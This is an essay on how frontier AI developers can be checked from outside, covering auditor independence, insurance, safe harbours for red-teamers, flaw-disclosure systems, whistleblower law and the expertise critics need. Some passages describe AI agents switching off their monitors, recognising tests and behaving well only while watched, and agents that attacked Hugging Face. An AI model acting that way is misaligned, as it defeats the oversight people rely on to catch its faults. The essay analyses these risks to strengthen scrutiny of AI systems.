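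The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has already passed a law creating a pilot with up to five IVOs. Certification by one of them would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under these plans developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Competition might then reward the most lenient IVO, because developers would rather hire one likely to approve their models. The Gujarat experiment supports this objection. The regulator there certified auditors and could remove them, but those powers had little effect when it seldom checked the auditors' work and the plants still hired them. Licensing would probably work better if the state regularly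 rechecked a sample of audits and published the results.

AI Frontiers recommends mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would have to pay for the resulting harm out of its own capital, so it would want an accurate assessment even if the developer had chosen the insurer. The insurer could charge a careless developer more, or refuse coverage until the developer improved.

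This incentive is weaker for the disasters that most worry AI safety researchers, because an insurer can't lose more than its policy covers or its capital allows. Suppose a model had a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage would be $500 million a year, but if the policy paid at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected payout would be only $10 million, and it would have little reason to price the rest. Insurers also rely on records of past claims, which don't exist for a new kind of catastrophe. Insurance looks more useful for common, moderate harms, such as an agent damaging a customer's computer systems. Insurance alone also wouldn't inform the public, because an insurer can keep its assessment private.

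Developers could also pay into a common fund that supports all the reviewers. If the fund paid a fixed fee whatever a reviewer concluded, no single company could punish a reviewer by withholding money. Gujarat's central pool worked this way. Whoever controlled the fund would gain influence, so the companies should not run it. METR already avoids direct payment by taking donations, but critics such as Bak-Coleman object to the donors' influence. A compulsory levy on developers would reduce reliance on donors. Neither donations nor a levy would stop a developer from denying access to a reviewer it disliked.

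Public appointment deals with that problem more directly. A government body could keep a list of qualified reviewers and assign one to each developer for a fixed period. The developer might have a right to object to a person with a conflict of interest or a poor security record, much as OpenAI can object to Transluce's staff, but it would have to give its reason to the government body, which would decide. There are too few reviewers to appoint them as randomly as in Gujarat, but the government body could rotate them and ask a second team to repeat a sample of the first team's tests on the same version of a model.

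This would take money and expertise that many governments lack, and officials may have their own reasons to favour a national AI company. It would also need enforcement. Gujarat could close a plant and cut off its water and electricity if it failed to submit an audit, yet roughly three in ten plants in the study did not submit one in a given year. Some had closed, some disputed that the rule applied to them, and others risked the penalties.

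## What protects people who test or speak out without permission?

Because a developer decides who examines its unreleased models, it can leave out the people most likely to find fault. Even researchers who only want better access to released models may need connections. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported that researchers had a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped an application, and that people without contacts might never get a reply. Some faults will therefore become known only if outsiders look for them uninvited or employees speak up.

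### Who exposed large corporate frauds

In other industries, uninvited people have exposed much of the misconduct that official checkers missed. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. They drew these from shareholder lawsuits against US companies with at least $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004, excluding weak cases such as those that courts dismissed or that companies settled for less than $3 million. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed each alleged fraud. In 152 cases it was someone outside the company's own system of governance, a group that by their definition included ordinary employees.

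| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Law firms | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job includes catching false accounts, together exposed fewer than one fraud in five. When Dyck and colleagues weighted the cases by the size of the fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose to 24 per cent, probably because reporters gain more from exposing bigger frauds.

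Employees often come across evidence in their ordinary work, but revealing it usually harms their careers. Of those who revealed it under their own names, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15 per cent of auditors whose client's fraud somebody else exposed.

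Money seems to have encouraged employees to expose fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. Such frauds are common in healthcare, where employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The researchers found no sign that the protection against retaliation Congress gave employees in 2002 had any effect, but they could study only a short period afterwards.

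The study covers only frauds that became public, so it can't show who stops misconduct early or how much goes undetected. The companies settled without admitting guilt, and some may have been careless, not dishonest. The researchers also credited only whoever started the exposure. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower. If an employee had secretly tipped off a journalist, the researchers would have credited the journalist.

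The comparison with AI companies is loose. Short sellers and lawyers can make money by finding fraud because it breaks the law and usually moves a share price. A misleading safety test may be legal, and nobody can short an unlisted company's shares. Because fewer people are paid to look for problems at AI companies, employees and unpaid testers matter more.

### The risks for independent testers

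To test whether a chatbot will write instructions for a crime, a researcher has to ask it for them, which the company's usage policy probably forbids. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues examined seven developers in 2024 and found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited most research of this kind. The terms let a company close the researcher's account or sue.

A company can end a research project by closing the researcher's account, because most leading models are available only to account holders. Researchers have reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest work. After an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures, the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. He spent hundreds of dollars replacing lost subscriptions, and Midjourney also blocked his credit cards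 and email addresses.

Lawsuits are a more distant threat, but two US laws make them possible. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue anyone who enters a computer system without authorisation, and part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers people who bypass technical locks on copyrighted material. It is unclear how either law applies to someone who tricks a model with a prompt. When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

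Even if a company rarely enforces its rules, uncertainty about enforcement makes researchers change what they study, while criminals who want to misuse a model have no reason to be as careful. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who ran milder tests than the risks called for, or shared their most sensitive findings only with friends.

### The 2024 safe-harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Software companies have long made such promises to security researchers, and the 2024 proposal is for AI developers to do the same for research on any behaviour their usage policies forbid. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024).

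Under the legal part of the proposal, the company promises not to sue over good-faith research, treats the research as authorised access, and waives any terms of service that would prohibit it. Under the technical part, it promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, to offer an appeal if it does penalise them, and not to restrict research just because the results might hurt the company.

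In return, researchers must test only the systems the policy covers, report flaws promptly, and avoid disrupting the service. They must also keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they come across other people's private data, they must stop, report it, and delete their copies.

Criminals could claim to be researchers. The legal promise deals with this risk fairly well because it protects only people who can later show that they followed the rules. The technical promise is harder to keep because a company has to decide whether to block a suspicious account before it knows who is using it. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. An independent appeal could correct mistakes afterwards.

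Someone outside the company has to judge whether a researcher acted in good faith. Otherwise, the company could withdraw its protection from anyone who embarrassed it. A company can give up its own right to sue, but it can't protect a researcher from prosecution, and in some places it is a crime to generate certain images even for a test.

### From a flaw report to a fix

A tester who finds a flaw also has to tell someone who can fix it. Software security has a routine for this called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before telling the public. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed a version for flaws in AI models, many of which aren't security holes in the usual sense.

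The same trick often works on several companies' models, so *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends central offices that pass each report to everyone affected. Companies and agencies would subscribe to labels. Meta, for example, would automatically receive any report tagged with the name of a Llama model. The proposal also includes standard report forms, rules for testers and a safe harbour.

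Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, have built a reporting system along these lines, after consulting 49 experts, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With such a system, a report would travel as follows:

1. The finder answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system directs the finder to the proper authorities and takes no report, because merely possessing the evidence may be illegal.
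2. The finder describes the flaw. Only six answers are compulsory, but developers also want the model's exact version and how the finder reached it, since a fault may exist in an app and not in the underlying model.
3. The system produces a report in a standard format that computers can read, and suggests recipients.
4. The finder chooses which developers, security agencies and public databases receive it, or downloads it and sends it to nobody.
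5. Each recipient tries to reproduce the flaw, decides how urgent it is and repairs it.
6. The finder publishes when the agreed period ends.

The first four steps would save a lot of work. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that one has 53 fields to fill in, another has seven, and only three accept anonymous reports. They also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

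The fifth step still depends on the developer, because FLARE-AI can deliver a report but can't make anyone act on it. The researchers have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. The 90-day limit puts some pressure on a slow company, but only if the finder can publish without fear of a ban or lawsuit. The reporting system therefore needs the safe harbour too.

### What companies now promise testers

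Protection has improved unevenly since 2024. After reading a draft of the safe-harbour proposal, OpenAI extended its own safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues welcomed the change but thought it was still unclear which activities the safe harbour covered.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which many firms use to receive reports from outside hackers, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A firm that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support the researcher if someone else sues. The safe harbour covers only the firm's own systems. HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement, but CyberScoop reports that adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profiles, so a researcher can look for one before testing.

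Anthropic's bounty policy on HackerOne covers faults in its infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and harmful answers, which Anthropic asks people to email separately. Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its rules, but it reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide, a power the 2024 proposal wanted companies to give up.

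Companies also pay for some reports, but these payment schemes cover the problems a company wants to hear about. A safe harbour also has to protect people who find something else. When OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty in March, it offered rewards for ways to hijack its agents that worked at least half the time. An attack that worked one time in ten would not qualify, although it would succeed about 100 times against 1,000 agents.

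OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from that programme too. It pays for some jailbreaks in private campaigns on subjects such as biological weapons, but it chooses the participants and requires them to sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement may be sensible for biology, but these campaigns are another form of invited review.

### Whistleblower laws

Testers can find out what a released model does, but they rarely learn what a company knew about it or which warnings its managers ignored. Employees know these things, but by speaking out they risk their jobs and, at companies that pay partly in shares, much of their wealth. OpenAI, for example, used to have departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it.

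California's SB 53 contains protections for whistleblowers. The European Union's general whistleblower directive also covers breaches of the AI Act. U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley has proposed a federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| | SB 53 | EU law | Proposed US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former staff, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and contractors |
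| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal law, security lapses that could expose AI technology to theft, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| Whom they can tell | The attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate | The employer or a public authority, and in limited cases the public | Federal authorities, Congress and their managers |
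| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Applies to the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Introduced in May 2025, not yet law |

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who sees the company exaggerate a test result might struggle to show that much danger, and so might be protected only if the exaggeration also broke the law's rules on honest reporting. A recruiter or salesperson who came across evidence would probably not meet the law's definition of a protected employee. Another California law protects employees in general, but only when they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law.

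SB 53 helps covered employees in court. An employee has to show only that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

Only the EU law protects people who go public. It covers them if they have reported a breach to the authorities and nobody took proper action in time, or if they reasonably believe the danger to the public is imminent. But most frontier developers' staff work in the United States and may be unable to rely on it.

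None of the three offers a share of any penalty. Such rewards could matter, since employees in the fraud study came forward far more often in the industry where rewards were common. But rewards would also attract exaggerated claims, and an AI regulator would need the expertise to identify them.

### OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research.

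According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

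Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove her access.

OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a serious breach beyond what the three described in their open letter, but it did not say what the breach was. METR declined to comment.

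Outsiders can't tell which account is right. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz writes that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. He also accepts that an employer may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish what it knows about former staff. If OpenAI has strong evidence, it could show the evidence to an independent person both sides trust, who could then say whether it justified the dismissals.

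Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage other staff. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders (CNBC (2026)). This is only his account, but an employee who doesn't know which conversation got a colleague fired has good reason to avoid all such conversations.

SB 53 might not have helped Korbak even if everything he said was true. The law protects disclosures to managers and public authorities, and METR is neither. His internal warnings have a better chance of protection, but he would have to show that they concerned a danger serious enough for the law to cover and that they contributed to his dismissal.

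### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics

Critics outside the company can face legal pressure too. In 2025 Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing it over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. OpenAI's lawyers used the case to demand documents from several nonprofits that had criticised the plan, including Encode and the Midas Project.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his home during dinner. It covered his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was campaigning for SB 53 at the time, and Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics of its lobbying on the bill.

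Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had itself entered the dispute by filing a brief supporting Musk's position. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups that had joined in, and that subpoenas are a normal part of a lawsuit. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

Kwon's explanation justifies some of the questions to Encode, since a court may reasonably want to know who is behind a brief. It doesn't explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill. It applies less well to the Midas Project, which had taken no part in the lawsuit. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said he would gladly have answered a question about Musk's money, but that OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, official and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly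 that the affair "doesn't seem great".

Such a demand can do harm even if a judge later narrows it. A small nonprofit has to pay a lawyer to answer, and former employees who spoke to it in confidence may fear that their old employer will read what they said.

### What should stay confidential

Neither testers nor employees should be free to publish everything they find. A working jailbreak that makes several companies' models help with biological weapons is dangerous until every affected company has fixed it. A database of unfixed flaws would attract thieves, so FLARE-AI by default keeps no copy of the reports it produces. Users also have a claim to privacy, and a log that proves a company ignored a warning might contain a stranger's medical questions.

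Trade secrets deserve some protection as well, because a company that can't trust its staff with its training methods will share those methods with fewer employees, including fewer safety researchers. Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper outside scrutiny, agree that many details about safety and security should stay confidential. They support safe harbours only for auditors who follow established good practice, so that careless auditors remain liable for the harm they cause.

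These are reasons to control who receives the information more than reasons for silence. US trade secret law lets an employee give a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. The recipient can then investigate without publishing the secret. A tester can likewise announce that a flaw exists and how serious it is, while giving the working prompt only to the companies that need to fix the flaw.

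Conversations with outside evaluators are harder to classify, because evaluators aren't public authorities but often understand the evidence better than officials do. A developer could remove much of the uncertainty by stating in writing which organisations its staff may talk to and what they may share. The three dismissed employees asked OpenAI for such a rule in their letter, and OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations.

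## How much technical knowledge does a useful critic need?

A tester or employee who is free to speak may still be wrong. Companies often reply to critics that they don't understand the technology. That reply matters when the criticism depends on knowledge of AI, but some complaints about an AI company require none.

### Matching knowledge to the claim

Anyone who reads carefully can usually judge whether a company kept a promise. Critics didn't need to know how xAI trains its models to see that one of them had exceeded the company's own limit on a dishonesty test. A lawyer may do this work better than an engineer, because so much of it depends on definitions and exemptions. But a promise can contain a technical term. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex began with the wording of OpenAI's framework and soon moved to whether the model could work alone for long periods, which critics could not settle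 just by reading.

A critic needs statistics and some knowledge of research methods to judge whether data support a conclusion. A social scientist with access to the survey data could have made METR's complaints about Anthropic's staff survey without ever having used a language model.

Judging whether a test could have revealed a danger takes experience with models. The critic has to know how a model's behaviour changes with its instructions, tools and working time, and how it behaves when it detects that it is being tested.

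Whether a risk is acceptable is partly a question of values. Engineers may be able to estimate how often a system will fail, but that gives them no special authority over how much danger other people should accept, or for whose benefit. A bus driver's opinion on that question counts as much as a programmer's, though both need a decent estimate of the danger before they can judge whether it is acceptable.

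The sociologists Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, draw a similar line between the technical and political phases of a public dispute. They want wide participation in the political phase. In the technical phase they would listen only to people with relevant expertise, because having a stake in an answer is not evidence that it is right. But they accept that the stakes can change how specialists should report their doubts. They imagine a case in which strong gravitational waves, which are ripples in space, cause cancer in people living near power lines. They say physicists who are almost certain that such strong waves don't exist should not change their minds, but should tell officials that their remaining doubt, though too small to justify more physics research, might still justify precautions when lives are at risk.

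### What 300 runs without a failure can show

Suppose a company reports that it ran an AI agent 300 times and that the agent never tried to switch off the software monitoring it. A statistician can work out how much this proves:

1. Call the agent's true failure rate p. If the runs are independent, the probability of 300 runs without a failure is (1 − p)^300.
2. If p is 1 per cent, that probability is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent.
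3. A true rate above 1 per cent would therefore produce such a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound.
4. For other numbers of runs, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. Here it is 3/300, or 1 per cent.

The company may have seen no failures, but its agent could still fail about once in every hundred runs. The statistician would also ask whether the runs were independent. If the company repeated each of 30 tasks ten times, and the agent always behaves the same way on the same task, the 300 runs amount to only 30 independent observations. The bound then rises to 3/30, or 10 per cent.

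All of this concerns the failure rate under test conditions. If the test brings out only a tenth of the attempts that the agent would make in real use, a rate of up to 1 per cent in the test means the real rate could be up to 10 per cent. If the agent recognises every test and behaves well until it is over, the company could do 300,000 runs without learning how the agent behaves with customers.

The statistician can't tell from the results which of these cases applies. Someone who knows elicitation would start by asking about the set-up. Did the agent have permission to switch off the monitor? Was any task hard enough for the monitor to get in the agent's way? Did the agent write in its reasoning that it might be in a test? Who decided what counted as an attempt? The company could also train a copy of the agent to switch off its monitor in certain situations, then run the same test on the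 copy. If the test misses the planted fault, a clean result for the original agent means little.

Even if the test is good and the true rate is below 1 per cent, people could reasonably disagree about whether to release the agent. The answer depends on what the agent could do while nobody was watching, who would suffer, and whether they had agreed to take the risk.

### Contributory and interactional expertise

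A critic doesn't always need to be able to build a test to question its set-up. Collins and Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do a field's work, such as building a detector or training a model. People with interactional expertise can't do the work but know the field's language and reasoning well enough to discuss it competently with specialists. Managers of technical projects often have only interactional expertise in much of what they oversee, as do many peer reviewers.

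Interactional expertise comes from spending a long time talking with specialists. Reading is a poor substitute, because a field's publications leave out much of what its members know, including which publications to ignore. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper that claimed to link bursts of gamma rays with gravitational waves he believed he had detected years earlier. To an outsider it looked like a major discovery, but when Collins asked gravitational-wave physicists about it, he found that none of them had read it, because Weber had lost his credibility with them. An AI critic could likewise build an argument on a respectable-looking test that specialists stopped trusting a year ago.

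One of Collins's arguments with a physicist shows what an interactional expert can contribute. In 2000 he discussed LIGO, an American project to detect gravitational waves, with its director, Barry Barish. LIGO's detectors were to be 4 kilometres long, and Barish was confident they would work because a 40-metre prototype had already reduced unwanted vibration and other noise to nearly the level they needed, and the extra length would make up the difference. Collins asked whether the prototype had used the same optical arrangement as the full-sized detectors would. It had not. He then asked whether the new arrangement could bring new kinds of noise, and Barish agreed that it could, though he thought engineers could deal with it.

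Collins could not have designed either machine, but he knew enough to ask whether the test matched the thing being built. An AI critic should likewise ask whether a company's tests match the product it sells. Collins did not claim that his question entitled him to overrule Barish, who was responsible for the decision. An upgraded LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015.

### The imitation tests

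Collins also tested whether specialists could tell him from a physicist. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes two such tests. In the first, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist answered. Nine more specialists read the disguised answers and tried to identify his. Seven could not tell, and two picked Collins as the physicist. *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reported this result in the press.

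The test was easier than a conversation with a suspicious colleague would have been. According to Collins and Evans, the rules banned mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised the candidate's doctorate. Someone edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style, and the judges had to concentrate on the substance. Collins had also spent nearly ten years immersed in the field. His one success shows that an unusually dedicated outsider can acquire interactional expertise, but not that a busy reporter can do so in a month.

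By 2015 Collins had been going to about one meeting a year, and he took a second test to see how much he had lost. This time there were eight questions, and he added other groups for comparison. Markers gave each answer 1 to 4 points, so the maximum score was 32.

| Who answered | Average score from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average score from two social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
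| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their colleagues and well above physicists who worked down the corridor. Those physicists did hardly better than the social scientists, so their general scientific training had helped them little. Each group had so few people that the small differences mean little, but the gap between 25 and 19 is hard to dismiss.

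The two social scientists in the last column, who had no special knowledge of the subject, gave everyone roughly the same marks and could not tell a specialist's answer from an amateur's. Two physicists at another university, who worked on optics and particle physics, did little better. This suggests that readers outside the field may struggle to recognise the better-informed side of a technical argument by how its answers sound.

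Collins had also fallen behind without noticing. One question was why a future detector should be underground. He thought the other physicists had answered wrongly, because he remembered that wind above ground would disturb the detector's mirrors. His explanation had been the accepted one a decade earlier, but specialists had since decided that tiny ripples in the earth's surface mattered more. AI changes much faster than gravitational-wave physics, so a critic who left a laboratory two years ago may be confidently describing methods that nobody uses any more.

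Gaining interactional expertise may also make a critic less independent. Collins went to nearly every conference the physicists held, made friends among them, and came to like their project. This is a smaller problem for a sociologist than for a watchdog. AI companies also control access to many of the conversations an outsider would need to join. For example, OpenAI limits which employees its assessors can interview, which makes it harder for the assessors to learn how its researchers think.

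Collins and Evans suggest questions for anyone who claims this kind of expertise. How long have you spent talking with the field's specialists? Can you tell on your own which publications they take seriously? Which of their questions would you fail to answer, and do those gaps undermine what you are saying? A critic who can't answer the last question should find someone who can before publishing.

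### Epistemic trespassing

Experts in other fields may have the most trouble taking these questions seriously. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) describes experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack the evidence or skill to judge. His main example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. When medical trials found no such benefit, Pauling accused the researchers of fraud and carelessness.

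Most trespassing is harder to spot, because many questions are what Ballantyne calls "hybridized", meaning they belong to several fields. Whether a chatbot could help a novice make a biological weapon is one of them, since the answer requires knowledge of biology, language models and experimental design. A biologist who doesn't know how to elicit a model's capabilities can trespass here, and so can an AI company's engineer who has never worked in a laboratory.

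Ballantyne's argument is about confidence. Suppose an expert holds a view on a hybridized question and realises that another field has relevant evidence or skills that she lacks. She has now learned something about how she formed her view, which is that she left out part of what a reliable judgement needs. Unless she has a good reason to think this makes no difference, she should become less confident. He considers three reasons she might give:

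- **The other field has nothing to offer.** An astronomer can ignore astrologers for this reason. But researchers are often too quick to dismiss fields they don't work in, and an outsider who wants to show that a field is worthless usually has to learn a lot about it first.
- **Her own evidence settles the question.** This is possible, but if the answer were so clear, she would have to explain why people who know the other field are still arguing.
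- **Her skills carry over.** Experiments give this only limited support. In one, schoolboys who had learned how light bends in water adjusted faster when researchers moved an underwater target to a new depth, but the new task was very like the old one. In another study, about three-quarters of the pupils who were told that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked the captain's age, gave a number. They had applied a familiar method where it made no sense.

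Ballantyne and Dunning write in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* that skills are less likely to carry over the further an expert moves from their own field. Even good general habits, such as looking for other explanations, don't help much if the critic doesn't know the field well enough to think of any.

Critics can still investigate questions outside their field, because Ballantyne objects only to their holding confident opinions on them. He also allows experts to make conditional claims. The statistician in the earlier example could say that *if* the test would have exposed the failure, the rate is probably below 1 per cent, and leave someone else to judge whether the test would have exposed it. A critic also doesn't need to be an expert on the subject of either statement to point out that two of a company's statements contradict each other. And people from different fields can work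 together, so that each checks the part of an answer that the others can't.

One philosophical reply to Ballantyne is that he separates fields too sharply. Many fields overlap, and an expert may know enough about a neighbouring one to correct a specialist in it. For example, a blood specialist may reject a cancer specialist's plan for a bone marrow transplant because the patient can't absorb enough food to survive it. On this view, the critic's authority depends on how much the two fields share on the point at issue. A specialist in ordinary computer security could probably judge whether OpenAI had properly isolated the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since the problem is much the same for any software, but she would have less authority on why the agents attacked.

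The reply is convincing for people who regularly solve problems together, as doctors in a hospital do. But Collins's second test gives reason not to assume too much overlap. The astronomers worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists and had attended some of their seminars, yet still scored only 19 out of 32.

In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith makes the more basic objection that experts draw their own boundaries. A group of people who cite and promote each other can claim a subject and treat anyone else who discusses it as a trespasser, even if the group knows less than it thinks. Smith accuses string theorists of doing this, along with a school of American economists whose models, he says, bore little relation to reality and led to bad advice after the 2008 financial crisis. Other economists had been refuting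 the models for years, but the school kept its influence until critics took the argument to the public. He adds that outsiders may have new ideas and are under less social pressure to agree. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, Zeynep Tufekci, writing as a journalist, argued correctly that masks were useful while health authorities said otherwise.

Smith admits that cranks also spread dangerous nonsense about the pandemic. He and Ballantyne both rely heavily on memorable cases, and neither can say how often outsiders who contradict specialists turn out to be right. Smith's objection is especially strong in AI, where many of the people regarded as experts on a model's safety are current or former employees of the company that sells it. If a company says that only people who have built frontier models can judge them, it limits the pool of qualified critics to its current and former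 staff and its competitors. The objection gives specialists a reason to answer an outsider's argument instead of pointing to the critic's CV, though it doesn't show that the outsider is right.

### What AIDS activists and sheep farmers knew

Advocacy groups often face an "expertise barrier" that keeps people without specialised knowledge from taking a full part in decisions about science (Parthasarathy, 2010, *Breaking the expertise barrier*). American AIDS activists overcame it in the late 1980s. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how they became credible participants in medical research and changed how researchers ran clinical trials.

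The activists knew how patients behaved. Researchers wanted clean data, so they gave some patients a placebo and excluded people who were taking other medicines. But people with a fatal disease had strong reasons to get round the rules. Some had their pills analysed to find out whether they were real, some shared pills so that everybody got at least some of the drug, and some lied about what else they were taking. The data were therefore less clean than they looked. The activists argued that trials with more flexible rules would be fairer to patients and produce more reliable answers.

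They learned the science by starting with a particular trial and working back to the biology that explained it. They read research papers, went to conferences, and got help from sympathetic doctors and scientists. Mark Harrington, a New York activist with a background in writing, listed the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a glossary for his group. Brenda Lein, in San Francisco, was overwhelmed by the acronyms at her first meeting, but after reading about ten articles she decided that medical language was like surfers' slang and that she could learn it.

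AIDS activists also found allies among biostatisticians, who were already arguing about whether trials should use carefully selected patients or ones more like those doctors treat. The activists took a side in that argument. Susan Ellenberg, a government biostatistician, read their proposals and was surprised that many of them made good sense. Activists later gained seats on the committees that oversaw government AIDS trials. *AIDS and Objectivity*, a review of Epstein's book on the subject in Issues in Science and Technology, says that the conflicts over the drug AZT and the approval process fundamentally changed how the US Food and Drug Administration works.

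Collins and Evans treat the activists as a model of interactional expertise, but they note that Epstein himself thinks this expertise mattered less to the activists' success than they claim. He has a point, because researchers couldn't run trials without patients, and the activists had influence over whether patients took part. They could also stage protests that embarrassed officials. Someone who had learned just as much immunology but represented nobody might have been politely dismissed. Learning the science also strained the movement, as the activists who mastered it grew apart from those who had not.

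Sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, never learned the specialists' language, and they had much less success. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills where their sheep grazed. In May, officials found lamb with 1,500 becquerels of radioactive caesium per kilogram, 50% above the limit. On 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks. According to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, restrictions across the country affected about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep, a fifth of the national flock.

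The ban lasted far longer than three weeks on many farms, and the last restrictions in Britain did not end until 2012. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* notes that officials had relied on a false model of how caesium behaves in upland soils. They expected the soil to bind the caesium, as clay does, but in the acid, peaty soil of the hills, plants could still absorb it, and the sheep kept eating the contaminated plants.

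The farmers had not known this about the soil, but they knew how hill sheep and hill farms work, as Wynne describes in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*. When an official suggested feeding the sheep on straw, farmers replied that sheep like theirs wouldn't eat it. When scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test a mineral that might absorb the caesium, farmers warned that animals used to open hillsides would lose condition in a pen and spoil the experiment. The scientists later abandoned the experiment. Officials also overestimated how much valley grass the farmers had, and so underestimated how much damage it would do to keep the lambs back from market.

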